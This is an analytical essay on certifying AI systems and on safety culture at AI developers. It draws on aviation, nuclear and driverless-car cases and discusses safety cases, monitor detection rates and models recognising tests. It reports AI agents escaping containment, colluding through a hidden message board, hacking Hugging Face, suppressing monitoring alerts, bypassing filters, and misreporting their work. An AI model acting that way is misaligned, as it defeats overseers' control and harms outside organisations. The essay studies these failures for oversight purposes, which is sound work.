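Some findings don't depend on a comparison with other companies. The test with a standard Volvo is good evidence that switching off the crashed car's emergency braking made the Tempe crash more likely or more severe. Investigators can often establish the effect of a specific decision in this way. It is harder to establish that a poor safety culture caused the decision, and this remains a matter of expert judgement.

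Engineers could compare the damage to an O-ring with a design that allowed none, but AI developers often lack an agreed limit of this kind. This makes it difficult to say when they have drifted into unsafe practice. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of a limit increases the danger, because unsafe practices can become standard without anyone noticing, but it also makes their claim harder to test. AI developers do discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

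They concede that "consistency is not proof". A safety researcher's resignation or a revised safety policy might be a sign of normalization, but either could also occur in an organisation that is learning. They propose checking whether changes to safety policies follow new evidence about safety or the moves of competitors. This is a good idea, but the two are often hard to tell apart, because a competitor's release adds commercial pressure and also shows what such models can do.

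The two papers disagree about which dangers matter. Barkett and colleagues worry about a future failure so large that nobody could recover or learn from it, and they cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents as a warning. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about future systems and want to focus on AI in use today. Their advice about organisations is similar, so a company can give its safety reviewers the power to stop a release without settling that disagreement.

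### Does certification just produce paperwork?

The Nimrod's safety case is the best evidence for a common objection, that certification leads companies to produce documents instead of improving safety. Kroll and colleagues raise a version of this objection about AI, where many proposals ask developers to document their data and models. They cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who warned that auditing can become a set of "expensive but meaningless rituals". Bad paperwork can also do harm, because a long file reassures people and makes important information hard to find.

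The objection is right about some audits, but others in these same cases found serious problems. Uber's managers sometimes checked video of their drivers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 who had broken the rule against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. But managers usually checked only after somebody had reported a driver, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the employee in the Tempe crash.

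Random checks would probably have noticed her behaviour. If she usually looked down for a third of the time, a manager who checked ten random moments would have had a 98 per cent chance of catching her looking down at least once. Uber also recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody could work out how common violations were.

Comparing the cases suggests that an audit is more useful when auditors check the evidence themselves and don't presume safety. Uber's managers watched people work, while QinetiQ hadn't read the documents. The people behind the Nimrod's safety case started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, so they saw an unsolved hazard as unfinished paperwork. The Boeing panel talked to employees at many levels and found that their answers differed from senior managers', which it couldn't have learned from the company's written procedures.

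These are only a few cases, and the investigators knew from the start that something had gone wrong. An experiment provides stronger evidence about the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired the firms that audited their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported the results of a different system for a random group of factories. Their auditors were assigned by lot and paid from a central fund, and someone else repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety case, but an AI developer that hires its own assessor creates the same conflict of interest.

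Even an accurate audit improves safety only if the organisation acts on it. In 2016, two years before the first crash, Boeing's survey revealed the pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. An assessor should therefore ask for earlier audits as well as current records, and check what the company changed in response to those audits.

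## Could a general-purpose model be certified?

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer never specified. To certify something, an assessor normally needs stated operating conditions, a list of hazards, an integrity level, behaviour in use that matches behaviour in tests, and a fixed version. A product that contains a general-purpose model can often meet all five requirements, but the model on its own can't yet meet most of them.

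A hypothetical driverless forklift uses a language model to turn a warehouse worker's spoken instruction, "Take the pallet by the door to bay 4," into a destination. The same model writes software and answers chemistry questions for other customers.

### Operating conditions and hazards

The forklift's makers can state its operational design domain, which might be a flat, dry floor, a top speed of 2 metres a second and instructions in English. The model's developer can't do the same, because people buy the model for uses that nobody has listed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", and a general-purpose model has no single context.

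The developer could publish a list of permitted uses, but a written limit does little if the product lets people ignore it. Dobbe gives the example of a Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016, when his car, on Autopilot, didn't brake for a lorry crossing the road. The NTSB found that the car's design let him stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the company had warned against. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse some requests, but it loses that control if it releases the weights.

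The forklift has a short list of hazards, such as hitting somebody, and the nearest equivalent for models is a list of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible for a testing programme, but it weakens a hazard list because a hazard that nobody can measure can still kill people. OpenAI put some less developed concerns, including models that deliberately underperform, on a separate list for research.

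A model's ability to do something also isn't a hazard in the engineering sense. Nancy Leveson, whose work Dobbe applies to AI, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions. For example, a forklift is in a hazardous state when it is moving at full speed with a person one metre ahead, and engineers can design it to avoid that state. The ability to carry out cyberattacks doesn't fit this definition, because the danger depends on who is using the model and which tools and networks it can reach.

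### Integrity levels for models

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels that are a little like integrity levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development too.

But these levels grade what a model can do, not what a function does in a particular product, and they have no target failure rate. An assessor who can set an integrity level for the forklift's emergency stop can't set one for the language model without knowing what will depend on its answers.

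### Do models behave the same way in tests and in use?

Unlike a brake, a model might perform better during an inspection if it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests until regulators exposed the company in 2015, but its engineers had written software to recognise the tests, and investigators could look for that code. A model could learn to behave differently under observation without anyone intending it, and nobody can find the behaviour by reading its weights.

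In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) cite an episode from the testing of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, as evidence that models can sometimes recognise tests. By September 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers track test recognition and set thresholds for blocking a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation shows that a leading developer treats test recognition as a practical problem, but it doesn't establish how often current models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes when they do.

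Even partial recognition weakens test results considerably. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without misbehaving. By the rule of three, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. If it recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests count, and the limit becomes

3 / (3,000 × (1 − q))

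If q is 0.9, the assessor can claim only that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100 of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. The assessor also has to know q, which is hard to measure if the model's output doesn't show when it suspects a test. The most dangerous scenarios may be the easiest to recognise as tests, because testers usually have to invent them.

### Which version gets the certificate?

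A developer can keep a version fixed by storing its weights, so this condition is technically the easiest to meet. It is harder in practice because developers replace their models so often.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the release was cancelled because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, which supports testing. But a certificate for GPT-6 Astra would have been poor evidence about the next version, despite the small change in version number.

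A certificate would have to specify the model's exact weights and the standing instructions, tools and filters around them, since a change to any of these can change what the model does. A regulator could approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, but that would work only if each new version had to pass a test that it couldn't recognise as a test.

### Certify the product and don't trust the model

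One way round these problems is to certify a product with a limited use and treat the model inside it as an untrusted component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for machines such as cars, drones and robots. "Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model. The proposal would let the model interpret scenes and suggest plans, but not control the machine directly.

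For the forklift, the engineers would first write a contract for the model, stating the conditions it needs and the form its output must take. The model might have to return either one of the warehouse's 60 bay numbers or "unknown". Ordinary software would then check that the bay exists and that the pallet is allowed there, and plan a route on a map. Meanwhile, a laser scanner would monitor the path, and a separate controller would brake if anything came within 2 metres.

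At its top speed of 2 metres a second, the forklift travels 0.4 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If it then slows by 2 metres a second every second, it needs another metre to stop. The total stopping distance of 1.4 metres is the same whether the model chose bay 4 or completely misinterpreted the instruction. An assessor can check the scanner, controller and brakes without understanding the model, as with run-time assurance in aircraft.

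This approach protects only against hazards that somebody has listed and that the checks can detect. If the model sends bleach to a bay next to acid, the scanner won't detect the hazard, so the storage check needs data on what is on the pallet. Some uses, such as medical advice, have no simple check, which was also the problem with the No Entry sign detector. An agent that writes and runs its own code can also take far more actions than a model that only chooses between 60 bays.

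Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and do not report certifying a finished product. The open problems they list include how to write good specifications and how to make sure the software's simplified picture of the world matches reality. Their approach is still the most practical available answer for physical machines, because it builds on methods assessors already use.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

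The forklift illustrates a principle Dobbe takes from Leveson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A forklift can be safe even if its model is unreliable. If managers switch off the scanner because it keeps stopping the forklift for cardboard boxes, the forklift can be dangerous even with a model that picks the right bay 99.99 per cent of the time. In this view, safety emerges from how the technology, people and organisation work together, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone.

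Dobbe uses Leveson's idea of a process model to work out what the whole system needs. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs goals that include safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate understanding of how it behaves. He applies this to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The risk-scoring system influenced decisions, but it relied on illegitimate inputs and had no safeguards, and its design did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Greater accuracy would have reduced false accusations, but families would still have needed a way to challenge them.

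The system-safety view supports certifying products in the setting where they are used, but the model's developer still can't leave all the safety work to its customers. Thousands of products may use the same model and so share its faults. A model can also do harm before any customer receives it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system in that case included the agents, the computers meant to contain them and the staff meant to watch them, and only OpenAI could make it safe.

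### Making the developer prove safety first

Another answer is to require the developer to present a safety case before it trains or releases a model. Wasil and colleagues call their version "affirmative safety". A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit, rather than just report that nobody had found a problem.

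Their examples include limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. They offer the figures only as illustrations and don't give a period for them. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied per year, a developer would need 300,000 years of trouble-free operation to demonstrate it by experience alone. It would therefore have to rely on other evidence, which they sort into four groups:

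- **Behavioural evidence** comes from what the model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train the model at a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only how to please the novice.
- **Cognitive evidence** comes from inside the model. Testers could give a developer 100 models that behave identically on certain inputs, some of them trained to ignore instructions when nobody is watching, and ask it to pick those out.
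- **Developmental evidence** comes from how the developer built the model, ideally with a mathematical guarantee that it will stay within certain limits.
- **Operational evidence** concerns the company, including its information security, its safety culture and its ability to respond to an emergency.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no examples of research on models' internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen such a case, and few formal guarantees for the most capable models. Their proposal therefore describes what a regulator should ask for but does not show that any developer could supply it.

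OpenAI moved towards this approach after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover the release of a model.

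Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

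According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI also conceded that it couldn't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. It therefore depends heavily on isolating and monitoring the model during training.

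OpenAI's approach differs from affirmative safety mainly in who decides. Wasil and colleagues want a regulator to set the limits and review the evidence, whereas OpenAI's own executives approve its training runs. The company said in September that its proposed international standards weren't meant as a licensing or approval system, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In December, its chief executive and president proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. In conformity assessment terms, a company that approves its own safety case is making a declaration, regardless of the quality of the case.

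Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but didn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that they rely on listing the risks, which leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model won't secretly work against its safeguards while employees use it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four narrower claims that the research organisation Apollo Research agreed to assess at OpenAI, and these give the argument a good structure. The evidence below is invented.

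| Claim | Evidence | Objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage subversion | Reviewers checked the training tasks and how the developer scored them | They read only a sample and may have missed tasks that rewarded cheating |
| Strong tests don't provoke it | Testers tried 3,000 times without success | The model may have recognised the tests |
| The model hasn't attempted it in internal use | Monitors found no attempts in 100,000 sessions | The monitors may have missed some |
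| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | They caught 270 of 300 attempts that testers had planted | Real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones |

The fourth claim is the hardest to support, and the third depends on it. If monitors catch a share d of attempts and find none in 100,000 sessions, the true rate of attempts is below 3/(100,000 × d) with 95 per cent confidence. With the 90 per cent detection rate from the planted attempts, that limit is one in 30,000 sessions. If monitors catch only 1 per cent of real attempts, the limit is three in 1,000, a hundred times the limit for a perfect monitor.

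The developer can plant more varied attempts, including some by outsiders who don't know how the monitor works. It can also avoid teaching the model to hide its reasoning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping that reasoning from the automated graders that score the model, so that training doesn't reward reasoning that merely looks good. But the planted attempts can still include only those that somebody thought of. OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom, so the detection rate may be lower for the next model than for the one tested.

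A careful assessor would therefore accept only a narrower claim, that the monitors catch about 90 per cent of the kinds of attempt the testers planted. The developer would then have to limit the damage from the rest, and do it quickly. Under rules that OpenAI adopted in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Software can do a lot in half an hour, so the safety case would also need evidence that the model can't reach anything important in that time.

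### Approving the organisation

A regulator could instead approve the developer. In the European Union, a company that wants to certify a new airliner normally needs a design organisation approval from EASA. The company has to show that it has competent staff, a system for controlling its design work, and people who check compliance independently of the designers. Once approved, it can approve minor changes to its designs without asking EASA.

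Letting approved developers make minor changes themselves is attractive for AI because models change too often for a regulator to examine every version. An approved developer might fix a filter on its own authority but need a new review before training a more capable model. Deciding which changes are minor would be the hard part, because retraining can alter any part of a model's behaviour, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually work out what a different bracket will affect.

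The regulator would also need a way to judge the company. Wasil and colleagues suggest that independent assessors could score a developer's safety culture as part of its safety case, but researchers haven't established what score would be good enough. Barkett and colleagues warn that organisations can fully comply with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

Aviation requires a certificate for the airliner as well as approval of the organisation. A regulator that approved an AI developer without certifying its models would trust the organisation more than aviation regulators do, with less evidence about the product. Organisation approval would make more sense as a condition for training the most capable models than as a replacement for evidence about each one.

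### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

People often suggest nuclear power as a model for AI because it combines all three approaches, with approved operators, safety cases and strict limits on use. In October 2026, David Robinson, a safety employee who had recently resigned from OpenAI, called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

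*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most of the literature concerns weapons, international rivalry and treaties. Work on domestic safety regulation is newer, and Hatz describes it as quite optimistic that AI regulators can adapt proven methods, such as a single oversight body with deep technical expertise, predefined risk limits, and incident reporting systems.

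The review also lists many differences. AI is software that people can use for almost anything, private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly, and there is no agreement on how dangerous it is. Inspectors can also track uranium much more easily than copies of a program. Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts, helps identify approaches that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a reasonable conclusion about how researchers use the comparison, but the review doesn't test whether any of the proposals would make AI safer. It is also likely to underrepresent people who see no lessons in the nuclear case, because Hatz included only works that drew some.

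The most serious objection to certification is that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI models. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that reactors rest on well-established theory, while even AI's creators don't understand its inner workings. This affects what a regulator can ask for. American reactor designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, which they can estimate by combining the failure rates of the parts. For example, if a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. Nobody knows how to calculate a model's chance of deceiving its users from the failure rates of its parts.

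Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn’t law*, agree that regulators can't directly analyse deep-learning systems or audit them against a specification, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training. But they propose adapting, rather than abandoning, the idea of an expert agency like those that oversee aviation and nuclear power.

Good theory makes it possible to calculate a risk, but somebody still has to respond to it. Before the Chernobyl accident, engineers already knew about the effect of the control rods, but the organisations responsible didn't act on it. Hendrycks and his colleagues treat the poor understanding of AI as a reason to pay more attention to how its developers are organised. A regulator can't apply the nuclear industry's failure rates to AI models, but it could still require developers to report near misses and to give safety staff the power to stop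 a training run.

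## What is known about safety culture at the leading AI companies?

Most of the public evidence about safety culture at frontier AI developers comes from former employees, incident reports and a lawsuit. All of these sources are biased, because people who resign in protest are unhappy about something, companies write most of the incident reports themselves, and a plaintiff wants to win. Most of the evidence is also about OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so this evidence can't show how OpenAI's culture compares with its competitors'.

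### What former employees have said

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. OpenAI disbanded his Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with him, had announced a few days earlier that he was leaving, but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence.

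Leike's remark is a general judgement that outsiders can't test. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. This claim is more specific, and an assessor could check it in the company's records.

In May 2024, Vox revealed that employees leaving OpenAI would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifetime agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report, but until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

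David Robinson criticized OpenAI in more detail in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices, but that the company is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He blamed the rush from one launch to the next.

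OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers.

Robinson's account deserves more weight than most opinions about a company, because he worked on the safety reports. But people who resign and write essays aren't a random sample of staff. If 95 per cent of the 5,000 people at a hypothetical company think managers handle safety well, the 250 who disagree could still publish a critical essay every few weeks for years. People who stay aren't a neutral sample either, since many own shares in the company. Leike and Robinson made similar complaints more than two years apart and from different jobs, so a single personal quarrel is unlikely to explain both. An independent survey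 of all staff would show how many of their colleagues agreed.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, made a similar statement when he resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't give a specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so his letter is much weaker evidence about Anthropic than Robinson's essay is about OpenAI.

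### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

Incident reports can show what staff did, which is usually better evidence of a culture than what they say about it. OpenAI published two accounts of the breach on 26 August 2026, a long technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Instead, they used an internal software server as a message board to share ways of getting out. The dates below come mainly from the technical report.

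| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
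| 4–6 July | The agents' activity made the server crash | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the server and blocked the route they had used |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI hadn't yet detected the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
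| 19–20 July | A second security tool alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test, connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face |

An internal team therefore saw part of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff saw more of it two weeks before. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server both to communicate and to move through the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication.

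This failure to pass on information, like the one at Cruise, affected what OpenAI fixed. Staff dealt with the security holes they had found, but wiped the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. They then restarted the tests without recognising that agents had been cooperating.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is a clearer admission that its staff or procedures fell short. Neither account establishes why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have followed the rules they had, which would point mainly to the procedures, or they may have felt pressure not to interrupt a test, which would not. The decision looks a little like normalization of deviance, but that develops gradually, so a single decision isn't enough to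 show it.

OpenAI also had information that could have warned it before the test began. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. In a hazard analysis, OpenAI could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't solve, and whether the test needed so many of them.

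### Monitoring, escalation and the power to stop a run

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

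This estimate probably overstates the system's effectiveness. OpenAI made it after improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation. The estimate also covers only when an alert would have arrived, not how people would have responded. When an alert did arrive on 27 June, the people who received it let the run continue.

The changes to decision-making may therefore matter as much as the extra monitoring. OpenAI is writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The need for these rules suggests that its old procedures left some of these points unclear. It also wants alignment researchers to work with security staff on such incidents. Security staff may see a message board mainly as a route through the network, while alignment researchers might worry more that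 agents with separate tasks have started working together.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews this work, and so does a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board committee is more independent of management than the advisory group, but both are still first parties in conformity assessment terms. OpenAI was still developing many of the new procedures in August. An assessor would want to see a later case in which someone used the procedures to stop a run, and to know how long that took.

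### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI let three researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

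This is good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the organisation. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation and the response on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

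Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors in its reading and warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

Investigators of Boeing and Cruise interviewed far more people. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations of AI incidents, in which outsiders could interview staff, run the models and search the training data. An investigator with that access could ask the on-call staff what they knew on 27 June and whether they thought they were allowed to stop the test.

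Even so, OpenAI went beyond the two days it had first agreed to, inviting the researchers back twice when they found gaps in the data. The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent.

### Incidents at Anthropic and other developers

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

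Anthropic disclosed these tests nine days after OpenAI announced its own incident, and some of them were about three months old by then. Anthropic may not have noticed the earlier ones at the time, which would suggest weak monitoring, or it may have noticed them and waited to tell the public. An assessor would need the company's internal records to find out which. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

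Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when it wasn't sure an incident mattered. INSAG similarly advises reporting mistakes that have no apparent consequences, but it was writing about reports inside a plant, while OpenAI's promise is about disclosure to the public.

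### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak for its models. He also accuses it of misleading the public about those safeguards and of creating a public nuisance.

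California Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from breaking the law. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of that report. Bonta repeated the allegations in a newsletter the following Sunday, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

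Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. Pointing to a shared problem is a weak defence of OpenAI's safety culture, because all the labs may have a poor one. It is a better argument against treating the breach as proof that OpenAI is unusually careless.

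The public record supports some of the allegations better than others. Bonta says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's timeline shows that it missed some, but he would need evidence of what staff understood at the time to show that they ignored any. He also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, staff found the agents through the company's own security alert on 19 July and then contacted Hugging Face.

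In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control and how many tests it ran. Eighty cases in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, but 80 in ten million might include many that were brief and harmless. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also find more cases than one that doesn't.

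If Bonta could prove the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies, it would be the best evidence about the company's culture, because an assessor's main task is to compare written rules with what people do. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This could considerably change what is known, as Cruise's agreement with federal prosecutors did after the company's own lawyers had reported.

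### Paused training and withheld models

The companies have given up time and money for safety, which is some of the best evidence in their favour. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety work. The pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said these measures had cost it a lot and delayed its research.

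OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. This second escape suggests that the summer's fixes were incomplete, but if OpenAI noticed this agent sooner than the ones in July, its monitoring had improved.

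Both pauses followed an escape, so they show that OpenAI reacts to incidents, not that it acts on warnings. Its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive, because the company's own tests found the problem before the model reached the public. An assessor could cite it as a launch that managers stopped for safety reasons. However, several states were already investigating OpenAI at the time, and any new incident would have been very damaging, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have done the same a year earlier.

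OpenAI's published incident reports also count in its favour. The company volunteered unflattering facts, including the May observation and the decision to let the June run continue, and Bonta's lawyers can now use them against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which Bonta also cites. If companies learn from the lawsuit that openness mainly leads to legal trouble, they may publish less. Aviation deals with a similar problem by protecting some safety reports from use in punishment.

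### Studies of practitioners and ratings of companies

Researchers have interviewed people who build machine-learning systems, though not usually about one named company. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 practitioners how they managed social and ethical risks, and showed them two methods from safety engineering. One lists the ways each part of a system can fail, and the other, which Nancy Leveson developed, looks for unsafe control of the whole system. The researchers concluded that these methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

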